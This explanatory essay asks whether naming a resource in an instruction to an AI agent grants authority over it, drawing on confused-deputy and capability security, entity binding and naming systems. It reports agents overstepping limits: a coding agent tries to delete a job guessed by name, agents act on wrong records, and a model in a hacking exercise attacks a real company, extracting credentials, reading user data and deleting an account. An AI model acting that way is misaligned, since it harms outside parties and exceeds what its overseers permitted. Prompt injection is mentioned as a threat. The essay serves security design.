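# Should naming a resource in an instruction give an AI agent authority over it?

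## What it means to name a resource and to have authority over it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People instruct agents in ordinary language, naming resources to act on, such as a file, an account, a web address, or a server. The person giving the instruction may not own the resource or have any right to change it, but the agent may run with permissions broad enough to change it anyway. Computer scientists encountered an earlier form of this problem in the 1970s, on machines that many customers shared. One school of security research, object-capability security, holds that a reference to a resource and the authority to use it should be passed together. Researchers have had much less time to work out what that rule implies when the reference is a phrase in an English sentence.

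Suppose Maya tells her company's agent, "Clean up the supplier list at this link and remove the old entries." The link leads to another department's spreadsheet, which Maya may read but not edit. The agent, however, runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person and often has broader permissions than any one user. This account can edit the spreadsheet.

What has Maya's sentence granted? The question has five parts.

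1. Which resource do the words pick out? The link may open a workbook with several sheets, and more than one of them may list suppliers.
2. Whose authority does the agent use? Maya's stops at reading. The service account's does not.
3. Who supplied the name? Maya pasted the link, but she may have copied it from a stranger's email, and on another day the agent might find a link by itself in some document.
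4. Which actions does the instruction cover? "Clean up" could mean deleting rows, moving them to an archive or fixing the spelling, and "old" comes without a date.
5. Has the owner agreed? Nobody has asked the other department.

An agent can get one of these right and another wrong. It can open the spreadsheet Maya meant and still lack the authority to edit it. The third part matters most when somebody is trying to deceive the agent. In prompt injection, a person tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it will read. One defence is to track provenance, the record of where each piece of text entered the agent's working context.

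### From a sentence to a changed file

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* accordingly defines an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. The model acts through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. Other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes again. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never the code behind it.

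The harness is the software that runs this cycle. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between a model's output and external action. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, one of which sets the conditions under which an action proposed by the model may be carried out. This layer includes permission rules and prompts for human approval of a step.

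The harness places Maya's sentence in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes, next to the tool descriptions. The model writes a call to a tool that opens spreadsheets, with the link as the argument. The harness runs the call with the service account's credentials and returns the rows as text. The model then has to interpret "old". It might pick suppliers with no order in the last three years. It writes a second call to delete those rows, specifying the row numbers and the file's identifier, and the harness sends the request to the spreadsheet service. The service checks which account sent the request, finds a service account with editing rights, and deletes the rows.

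Maya's permissions play no part in that final check. The request carries the service account's credentials and, unless a developer has arranged otherwise, nothing that identifies Maya. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this separation as the root of the difficulty: the actor that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can be four different parties. According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), teams consistently fail to give a clear answer when asked whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of the two.

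The harness could have stopped the second call, since every call passes through it, but only if someone had built it to do so. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three agent toolkits and found that by default all three limit which tools a model can call, but none checks whether the agent should be making a particular call with those particular arguments.

### Designation, authority and entitlement

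Designation means picking out a resource by name, path, link, description or pointer. Maya designates the spreadsheet with a link and the rows with a description. Designating a resource doesn't require authority over it, just as anyone can write down the address of a house without having a key to it.

Authority is what a program is technically able to do to a resource, given the permissions it can use. This definition follows *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, which uses the word for the ability of a "subject" (a user or a running program) to access a resource. That ability can be indirect. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission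 to read a system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never had permission.

Maya is in the same position as Bob. She has no permission to edit the spreadsheet, but she can get its rows deleted as long as the agent does what she asks. The agent has in effect widened her authority from reading to editing, and quite possibly nobody in either department decided that it should.

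Entitlement is the right to act on a resource, given by someone who holds that right. The other department holds the right to edit its own supplier list. At some point the department or an administrator let the service account edit the file, perhaps so that the agent could add new suppliers every night. This permission gives the agent the authority to delete rows for Maya, but it does not mean that the department has agreed to the deletion. Someone can also have entitlement without authority. For example, a manager in the owning department who has lost her password is still entitled to edit the list but temporarily has no authority to do so.

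In everyday English, "authority" covers both the right to do something and the ability to do it, and the specialist literature is not much more consistent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which deals with people who act on behalf of others, an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes the act. That test does not depend on what the agent is able to do. Surapani and colleagues also mean something close to a right when they write that an AI agent may hold a valid token (a working digital credential) and still lack "delegated authority" for a request. Microsoft, however, applies the word "entitlements" to role activations, tokens and approvals, several of which are authority in the technical sense.

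Capability researchers disagree about these words. On their mailing list in August 2026, Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed a single coined word for permission and authority, and the discussion moved on to the difference between what an actor *can do* and what it *may do*. Alan Karp objected that he had a different distinction in mind. He gave the example of a website visitor, who has no permission to read the file that holds the home page but has the authority to see its contents, because the web server reads the file and shows them. This is the distinction between direct and indirect ability from *Paradigm Regained*, and both kinds of ability concern what an actor can do. Neither describes what an actor has a right to do, so a separate word such as "entitlement" is useful.

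Rob Meijer gave the same list a more everyday example. If he lends you his car, you can drive your pregnant wife to the hospital in it, which he never mentioned but would want you to be able to do. You can also drive it into the canal. Meijer attributes the second possibility to a technical limit, since he has no way to lend you a car that can be driven to the hospital but not into the canal. Cars offer little support for attenuation, which means making a weaker permission out of a stronger one, such as read-only access out of full access.

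Whether naming a resource should give an agent authority over it is therefore two questions. If authority means ability, it is a design question for the people who build harnesses. Maya's instruction directed the agent to the spreadsheet but created no new ability, because the service account could already edit it. If authority means entitlement, the answer depends on Maya's own rights. She may be able to pass on her right to read the list, but she cannot pass on a right to edit it, because she has none. The rows were deleted even though her instruction did not authorize the deletion in either sense.

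### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident with the same structure. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called his account "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The company's engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record these in a file called STAT, in the same directory. An ordinary customer's permissions would not have allowed the compiler to write to STAT, so the engineers gave it a special licence to write to files in its home directory.

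The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and allowed the request, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

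Hardy was interested in how hard it is to say what the compiler should have done differently. It could have refused names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might legitimately write there. It could have refused the name BILL, but then somebody would have had to amend the compiler for every other sensitive file put in SYSX. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. They could have discovered this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

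Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". Its authority came partly from the customer who ran it and partly from its licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, which helped until some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they contained fourteen ands and ors. He came to prefer a system in which the customer hands over, instead of a name, a reference that carries its own permission.

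A confused deputy, in the paper's original sense, is a program that is led to use its own authority for a party who lacks it. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler was supposed to have write access to SYSX. It used that access for the wrong purpose.

Ambient authority made the mistake so easy. A program has ambient authority when the identity it runs under lets it use a resource merely by naming it. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors and no keys, where a door opens whenever the person in front of it is deemed worthy. A person there cannot choose which rights to use and which to hold back. Unix files work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails.

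The agent's service account is ambient authority in this sense, with Maya's link in place of the customer's file name. But the cases differ in two important ways. First, Hardy's customer typed the exact name of a file, and the compiler could do only one thing with it. Maya's agent must also work out what she means by "old entries" and choose an operation, so it can go wrong in ways the compiler could not. Second, Maya means no harm, though an honest request can confuse a deputy as easily as a sly one. She may not know that the list belongs to someone else, or that the agent can do more to it than she can.

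Most systems today decide such requests with access control lists. Each resource has a list of the users or accounts that may use it and what each may do. When a program names a resource, the system looks for the program's identity on that list. In a capability system, the program instead holds capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each designate a resource and carry the authority to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described a similar idea, "ticket-oriented" protection, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The two arrangements can look like the same table of users and files, read by column for access control lists and by row for capabilities, and many security specialists long took them to be equivalent. Miller and colleagues argue that the table omits how a program refers to a file. With access control lists, a program gets the name and the authority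 separately, and the system combines them only when it checks the request. The list for the department's spreadsheet lets Maya read it and the service account edit it. Maya's link only names the spreadsheet, and the agent's request succeeds because the service account has permission to edit.

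## How capability systems make naming and authorising one act

In a capability system, a program can act only on things it holds references to, and each reference carries its own permission. The system's security therefore depends on how programs get references.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

The object-capability model treats everything as an object, whether it is a file, a printer or a running program. One object can send a message to another only if it holds a reference to it, and the message can carry further references. An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

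1. Initial conditions: the reference was already in place when the system started.
2. Parenthood: an object that creates another gets a reference to it, and at that moment nobody else has one.
3. Endowment: the creator can equip the new object with some of the references that the creator already holds.
4. Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

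Stating a resource's name is not one of the ways a program can gain authority over it. A program that learns the billing file's name has only a string, and it cannot present that string and have the system look up who is making the request. The rules remove ambient authority in this way. Miller and colleagues call the underlying property "no designation without authority" and derive the other properties from it. Every request has to designate a resource, so if the designation always carries the authority, whoever makes the request also chooses which authority to use.

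Introduction comes with a condition. The sender needs a reference to the recipient as well as to the thing it sends. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can therefore never acquire one, or, as Miller and Shapiro put it, "only connectivity begets connectivity". They give the example of a customer who wants to run a calculator program from a manufacturer she does not trust. She creates the calculator herself, gives it no references to the outside, and knows that it cannot send her figures home. (They leave aside covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of a program's work.)

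All this assumes that programs can't make up references. The programming language C++ violates this assumption because it lets a program turn any integer into a pointer to memory.

### Passing an open file instead of its name

Ordinary computers already support both styles, and Miller and Shapiro compare them using two Unix commands that copy a file. The first is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, starts the copying program cp and passes it the two file names as text. cp then has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, cp needs her full access to the file system.

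The second command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Before cat starts, the shell opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing. cat receives the open files as file descriptors, which are small numbers that point into a table the operating system keeps for that process. It does not receive the file names. Unix still runs cat with all of the user's authority, but cat needs only the two descriptors for this job.

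Capsicum, which its developers presented in 2010, has been part of the Unix-like system FreeBSD since version 9.0. A process that enters Capsicum's capability mode loses the permissions of the user who started it and keeps only its file descriptors, which can carry flags that restrict them to certain operations, such as reading. The process can no longer look up a file by name, but another process can still send it more descriptors.

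Tymshare's compiler could have worked like cat. The engineers would have given it a reference to the statistics file when they installed it. A customer who wanted debugging output would have opened a file of her own and passed it to the compiler. She could not have passed the billing file, because she had no permission to open it for writing. The compiler would have written statistics through the engineers' reference and debugging output through the customer's, so its choice of reference would have determined whose authority each write used. Hardy's compiler had no way to express that choice.

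The programmer still has to keep track of which reference is which. Miller and colleagues compare this to labelling each key when you receive it. A program that instead tries each reference it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy, even in a system without ambient authority.

Under the principle of "no designation without authority", passing on a reference that already carries authority passes on the authority too. The principle is easily misread as a rule that anyone who names a thing should get access to it. Tymshare's customer could type the name BILL, but in a capability system the name alone would have had no effect. A program with authority over the file must first turn the name into a reference. The shell did this for cat, and it could do so only because the user had permission to open both files.

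Maya's link is a plain name in this sense. A harness that treated it as a grant of authority because she had typed it would repeat Tymshare's mistake.

### Weaker references, and references that stop working

A reference gives full and permanent access to whatever it designates. Owners often want to give less than that, in which case they usually hand over a reference to something else.

Suppose the department that owns the supplier list wants the company's agent to add new suppliers every night. Its programmers write a forwarding program, a few lines long, which holds the real reference to the list. The forwarder passes on requests to add a row and drops all others. The agent gets a reference only to the forwarder, so it can add suppliers but can't delete them. Restricting access in this way is called attenuation.

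The forwarder also lets the department revoke access. In a design that Redell published in 1974, the forwarder comes with a second object, a switch, which the department keeps. The two objects share a variable containing the real reference. While the variable is set, the forwarder passes requests to the list. When the department uses the switch, it empties the variable, and the forwarder can no longer pass requests on. If the agent has given its reference to another program, that program loses access at the same moment, because it received only a reference to the forwarder.

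Miller and Shapiro note that the simple forwarder fails if the supplier list ever gives its clients a direct reference to itself. Forwarders also make audits harder. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of everyone with permission to access the object concerned. That list would include the forwarder but not the agent using it, so the officer would also have to read the forwarder's code to find out who can change the supplier list.

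### Are capabilities just access lists by another name?

Critics have long said that capabilities cannot be revoked. In 2001 Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote of unforgeable references that "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues concede part of this. After the department uses its switch, the agent's reference to the forwarder is still valid, so its permission remains. But the agent has lost its authority because it can no longer reach the list, and access to the list is what the department cared about.

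They trace the misunderstanding to a popular comparison between capabilities and door keys. Anyone can copy a key for anyone else, and one door can't stand in for another. If capabilities were like keys, the critics would be right that capabilities can't be revoked or contained. But nearly all the capability systems actually built used object references, which have neither problem.

Capabilities and access control lists differ in a practical way that matters a good deal for agents, despite the other charge, that the two are equivalent. An access control list has to name the parties it admits, so administrators prefer parties that are few and stable, such as user accounts, and every program running under an account shares that account's rights. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate party and can create new ones all the time. The list attached to the department's spreadsheet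 can easily admit "the service account", but not "the run of the agent that started at 9:14 to add two suppliers". Miller and colleagues grant that no theorem forbids such fine-grained lists, but in 2003 they knew of no system that had them.

Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper, and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince". Twelve years later, Jerry Leichter reread the paper and called it a nice piece of work that "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about what capabilities can't do by bringing in extensions to the model. He has a point about revocation. The basic rules don't include it, and an owner who hands out a direct reference without a forwarder can't revoke it later. But a forwarder is built from ordinary references and messages, so it is more a way of using the model than an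 extension of it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) later answered part of the equivalence question with a proof in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They designed a very small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a fixed ceiling of authority, and they gave it two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks the code's authority when the code writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the system checks earlier, when the code obtains a reference, so the code can't hold a reference for writing to a location above its ceiling.

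The capability rules and the access control rules both prevent unauthorised writes. The access control rules allow every program run that the capability rules allow, and some that they don't. Code that stores a reference it has no right to use, but never writes through it, runs to completion under access control and halts under capabilities. Chander and his colleagues had earlier proved an equivalence, but they modelled capabilities without the link between designation and authority. Much of the old argument was about which of these models should be called capabilities.

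### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

The same paper contains a less welcome result for capability enthusiasts. Rajani and colleagues offer what they believe to be the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. They imagine a program with a slot in which the attacker can put any code she likes. The program is free of such attacks if, for every memory location that she wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

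- the location ends up with the same value whatever code she puts in the slot, or
- she could have written its final value there herself, using only her own authority.

In the first case she has no influence, and in the second she has no need of a deputy.

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler meets this definition under the capability rules. A customer can make the compiler overwrite a file only by giving it a reference for writing to that file, and if she holds such a reference she could have written to the file anyway. Three other small programs fail:

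- Trusted code copies a value from a location that the attacker can write to into one that she can't. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the web server passes them on.
- Trusted code reads a true-or-false value that the attacker controls, then writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on what it finds.
- A reference to a protected location is already in memory when the program starts. Trusted code picks it up and writes the attacker's value through it.

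In each of these programs, the deputy already has the reference to the target. The attacker only influences what the deputy writes there and never designates the target.

Capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference for writing to any location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to herself. This result is close to trivial, since no code can ever write to those locations. Rajani and colleagues say the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They exempt code that a programmer has marked as deliberately acting on somebody else's input. Tymshare's billing code would need that exemption, because a customer's program legitimately affects her bill.

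Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that has influenced it, and refuses to write a value to a location whose owner ranks above that label. The full version also tracks influence through decisions, such as the choice between 41 and 42. It needs neither of the two conditions, but it takes more computing time and is overcautious. Of ten example programs, it stopped all five that contained attacks and also two of the five harmless ones.

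An agent can be in the same position as these deputies even if it holds only the references it should. Suppose it holds only the reference that lets it add rows to the supplier list, and a stranger emails it a false bank account for a new supplier. The agent may then enter the false account using the reference the department meant it to use.

### Secret links

Some web links are capabilities. Many document services will create a link that lets anyone who has it edit the document. The address contains a long random string, and the service checks nothing else. The link both designates the document and carries the authority to change it, and it is unforgeable in practice because nobody can guess it. Miller and colleagues describe an older, related mechanism called the password capability, which is a string of bits that gives access to whoever presents it. The operating system Amoeba used password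 capabilities.

The old complaint that capabilities spread out of control applies to this kind. In 1984 Boebert described an attack on systems that separate secret from ordinary material. A program with low clearance has a reference that lets it write to ordinary memory, and it stores a copy of that reference there. A program with high clearance, which may read ordinary memory but not write to it, picks up the reference and uses it to write secrets there. The attack works if programs can send references wherever they can send data. Most capability systems prevent this by keeping references and data apart, so ordinary text cannot contain a reference.

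A secret link is ordinary text. People forward it in emails, paste it into chats and leave it in browser histories, and every copy works as well as the original. The owner can cancel the link, but then everyone she meant to share it with loses access too. Until she cancels it, the service can't distinguish her colleague from a stranger who found the link in a log. A secret link in an AI agent's context is a capability that the model can copy into any tool call, including one that sends a message outside the company.

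Maya pasted a plain link, and the service checked which account was making the request. If she had pasted a secret editing link, it would have given the agent the authority to delete rows, even without the service account. But it would not have entitled Maya to delete them if, for instance, somebody had leaked the link to her. The two kinds of link can look very similar, so a user may not know which one she has pasted.

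### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

People choose resources by typing names or clicking on icons, and a program has to turn each choice into a reference. When a user picks a file in a standard file dialog, the dialog returns only the file's name to the application, which then opens the file using its general access to her files. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposed that the dialog return an open file instead. Applications would start with access only to their own program files and a limited scratch space, and would get anything else only when the user picked it in the dialog or dropped its icon on them. The dialog would look the same. Capability researchers call such a dialog a powerbox. It has to belong to the operating system, since it needs access to everything the user might choose.

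Yee calls this "security by designation" and contrasts it with "security by admonition", which relies on warnings and requests for confirmation. A user may have no idea why a program is asking for permission, but she knows the reason for an action she starts herself, so the system doesn't need to ask her to confirm it.

Some cases don't fit. A disk search tool needs access to the whole disk, and Yee suggested that users could grant this by installing the tool in a special folder. A link in a fraudulent email is harder to handle because the sender chose the address, so the user's click doesn't show where she meant to go. Yee saw no act of designation to use there and resorted to warnings. A link that Maya copies from a stranger's email into her instruction has the same problem.

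Developers built the idea into two working systems. CapDesk was a desktop environment built on capabilities from the ground up. Polaris, from HP Labs, applied the same approach to existing Windows applications without altering them or Windows. Yee reported that 20 of the 24 people who had tried an early prototype of Polaris found it comfortable enough for their daily work. They could still open a document in the ordinary, unprotected version of an application, where a virus would have had all their permissions.

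*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach from files to cameras, locations, the clipboard and other resources that belong to the user of a phone or computer. In this design, an application that needs photographs reserves a space in its window for a camera button. Trusted camera software, separate from the application, draws the button and receives the click. One click gives the application one photograph. For video, a record button gives it access until the user presses the button again. Permanent access is also possible, but the design deliberately makes it less convenient to request.

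The user must make the click herself and see what she is clicking on. The operating system therefore stops applications from drawing over the button or generating clicks. It also activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an application can't slip it under a finger already moving to tap. An application can still deceive the user, however. Roesner and colleagues point out that a malicious game could use location buttons as the circles on a tic-tac-toe board.

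To see how much access applications need, researchers examined 100 popular Android apps in 2011, when Android granted permissions permanently at installation. The apps used resources of this kind in 143 ways. In 62 per cent of these, the app needed access only briefly and in direct response to something the user did. Only five of the apps needed permanent access to anything. This is good evidence that designation can replace standing permissions on a phone. Agents are a harder case, because people often want them to work while nobody is interacting with them.

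The design also accepts speech. The camera software can register the phrase "Take a picture", and when the user says it, the application she is using gets one photograph. The spoken phrase can grant authority because the designers fixed the phrase, the resource and the kind of access in advance, and because the operating system takes the words directly from the microphone.

### Maya's sentence and Maya's click

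Suppose Maya's company replaced pasted links with a picker. When she asks the agent to clean up a supplier list, a window opens with the heading "Choose a sheet to edit". The spreadsheet service draws the window, and the agent can't change it or click in it.

Maya's click picks out one sheet, whereas her link opened a workbook in which several sheets might list suppliers. The service also fills the window using her permissions rather than the service account's broader ones, so the other department's list, which she can't edit, does not appear.

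Her click reaches the service through a channel that nobody else can write to. Her sentence reaches the model as text, alongside any emails and documents the agent has read, and a name in any of them could end up in a tool call. The heading also states the kind of access she is giving, whereas an instruction to "clean up" leaves the model to decide whether it may delete.

A picker would not show the agent which entries are old. But if the heading had been "Choose a sheet to read", Maya could have picked the other department's list, and the agent could have compiled the entries that looked out of date for her to send to the list's owners. The agent could not have deleted those entries, because it would have had no reference that allowed deletion.

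## Which resource the words pick out

When Maya clicks on a sheet in a picker, there is no doubt which one she means. But most instructions to agents consist only of words. If she had pasted no link and written only "Clean up the supplier list," the agent would have had to find the sheet's file identifier, because the spreadsheet service has no operation that accepts such a phrase.

### From a phrase to an identifier

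*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes how an agent should work out which resource a phrase refers to. The agent first compares titles, owners, dates and earlier conversation to collect every object the phrase could plausibly mean. It then scores each candidate between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. If one clearly fits, the agent binds the phrase to it by putting its identifier into a tool call. If several remain plausible, the phrase is ambiguous and the agent should ask. Ordinary agents often go straight from the phrase to a tool call.

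The spreadsheet service checks permissions after the agent has found a file, and the request it checks contains the file's identifier but not Maya's phrase. If her company ruled that her instruction authorizes the agent to edit "the supplier list", the agent would in practice be authorized to edit whichever file it had found. That file would depend partly on whose permissions the agent searched with, because a search under the service account can return lists that Maya isn't allowed to edit, and perhaps some that she isn't allowed to see.

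*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about Anthropic's coding agent, contains a small example of this, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague. The word "my" was the only part of the instruction that concerned ownership, and a comparison of names makes no use of it. Filtering the jobs by who had submitted them would have. (Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks targets guessed in this way.)

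Babu and Indukuri measured how often such errors happen in 60 test tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They ran the tasks with five language models and six ways of organizing the agent. The agents designed simply to carry out the task acted on the wrong object in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. No agent ever chose the wrong tool, so a test that checked only the choice of tool would have missed all of these errors.

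Those figures probably overstate how often agents would make such errors in ordinary office work. The tasks were built to contain confusable targets, and any action counted as an error when the instruction did not determine the target. Agents that had to identify the target before acting made no such errors, but they finished fewer tasks because they stopped to ask.

People usually ask when a reference is ambiguous. If someone walks into a room full of jackets and asks "What size is that jacket?", the natural reply is to ask which one. *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a 2026 paper on ambiguous references, starts from this example and cites earlier studies in which language models tended to pick one and answer. Models sometimes go ahead even when they have no candidate. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers removed necessary information from requests, and the agents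 tended to make up the missing arguments instead of asking for them.

### What the search shows the agent

An agent can only notice an ambiguity that its tools reveal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, kept the instruction fixed and varied the search results. In one of their 16 task types, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations are in that name. The agent can search, open a record and cancel a reservation, but it cannot undo a cancellation. Its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer, only describes its role.

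The tests covered 36 earlier agents and then three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead, averaged over all task types.

| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
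| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents acted on the record in front of them even when they could read in the search result that there was a second one. Most could report the number of records correctly when asked separately. The newest models always opened the second record and then refrained from acting. But when a second record existed and the search gave no sign of it, they were almost as likely to act as when there was only one.

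Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of care by the model can fix that last case. If everything the agent can read looks the same whether one reservation exists or two, it must be equally likely to cancel before asking the user anything in both situations. Telling it to be more careful does not help, because it will hesitate just as much over the only Sophia Silva as over one of two. If the two situations look slightly different, the probabilities of cancelling without asking can differ by at most the total variation distance between the situations, which is the largest gap in the chance of any event the agent could observe.

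A false statement by the user can make agents more likely to act when two records match. Some requests ended with the sentence "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when there were two. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted when there was one match, this sentence raised the rate of acting from 65 to 78 per cent. A false statement about the record itself had the opposite effect. When users said that an account they wanted deactivated had no projects, but the record showed one, agents went ahead much less often than when users didn't say this. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they had open, but not claims about other records.

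The same thing happened in tau-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A better lookup required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With it, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had with only one such customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

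From this they derive a rule for when an agent may act. An instruction takes certain things for granted, for example that only one reservation fits the name. Before acting, the agent should confirm that each of these assumptions holds or have the user settle it. Otherwise, it should tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. They cite as precedent the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction is ordinarily not authorized to act on it. On this view, Maya's phrase gives the agent no authority until somebody has settled which list she means, even if she is entitled to edit every candidate.

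### Why readable names are not unique everywhere

Designers of computer networks met the underlying problem long before language models. In 2001 Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn published *Names*, an essay on systems that assign names to things. He wanted three properties:

- The system is distributed, so that no central authority controls the names.
- It is secure, so that an attacker cannot make a name lead to the wrong thing.
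- People can read and remember the names.

He argued that a system can have any two of these but not all three, an idea that became known as Zooko's triangle. Internet domain names are readable and fairly secure, but everyone has to trust the central bodies that allocate them. If anyone may point any name at anything, the names are readable and need no authority, but they are not secure. A third option is to name a file by its hash, a long string computed from the file's contents. Anyone with the file can recompute the string and check that it matches, so no authority is needed, but nobody can remember the string.

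Wilcox-O'Hearn offered this as a conjecture and invited readers to prove him wrong. Finch (2012) objected on his blog that the properties are not independent. A central authority can reassign a name from one party to another, which breaks the link between the name and the thing just as an attack would. If Finch is right, domain names have only one of the three properties in full.

Petnames are a way to get all three by using several names for the same thing. Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues (2009), in *Security Usability of Petname Systems*, trace the idea through several people around 2000, among them the capability researchers Jonathan Shapiro and Mark Miller. It uses three kinds of name:

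- A pointer is unique everywhere and hard to forge, but usually unreadable. A cryptographic key is one example.
- A nickname is what the owner of the pointer chooses to be called. Any number of owners can choose the same one.
- A petname is what one user calls one pointer. For that user, each petname leads to exactly one pointer and each pointer has exactly one petname.

A phone's contact list comes close to this. In *Petnames*, by Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, Alyssa sees "Mom" on her screen when her mother calls. Millions of other people also have a "Mom" in their phones, but this causes no confusion because each phone looks the name up in its owner's list. When Alyssa's mother searches her own contacts for "Ben", she finds a research colleague she saved herself and "Alyssa ⇒ Ben Bitdiddle", a name Alyssa shared. The label shows that the name came from Alyssa, so her mother can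 tell that this Ben is Alyssa's friend.

Petnames also help against imitators. A fraudulent site at paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, may fool someone who glances at the address. A user who had given the real site a petname would see no petname on the fake one. Ferdous and colleagues stress that for this to work, the user has to assign each petname deliberately, and the system should warn her if a new one looks too much like an existing one.

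If Maya had saved one file under the petname "the supplier list", the agent could have looked up her phrase without comparing titles. Her words would then have referred to the file she had chosen, but the petname would not have given her the right to edit it.

In his essay, Wilcox-O'Hearn imagined software that would run on the user's own machine, be loyal to her and translate secure names into readable ones. An AI agent might seem like that assistant, except that his would look names up in a table, whereas a language model can produce a plausible translation for a name it has never seen.

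### A real company with the target's name

In 2026 an agent applied a name from one setting in another, with serious results. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built an exercise around the chat application of a fictional company, and the flag was the name of one of the application's users. According to the prompt, which did not list the systems in scope, the model had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model could reach the internet, and a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one was online.

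Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs of this exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that these runs extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described the most aggressive run in detail. The model had taken about 1,800 actions on the practice system without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company's website. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

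In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly treated the real company as part of the exercise because the company had the target's name and the model could reach it from the exercise network. In the terms used so far, the shared name is a matter of designation and the network access is a matter of authority, but neither is entitlement. Irregular could let the model attack the fictional company's system because Irregular had built it. It had no right to let anyone attack the real company, and it had not tried to. The name referred to the fictional company inside the exercise and to the real one on the public internet, and the model applied its permission to attack the first to the second.

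### What the model took as permission

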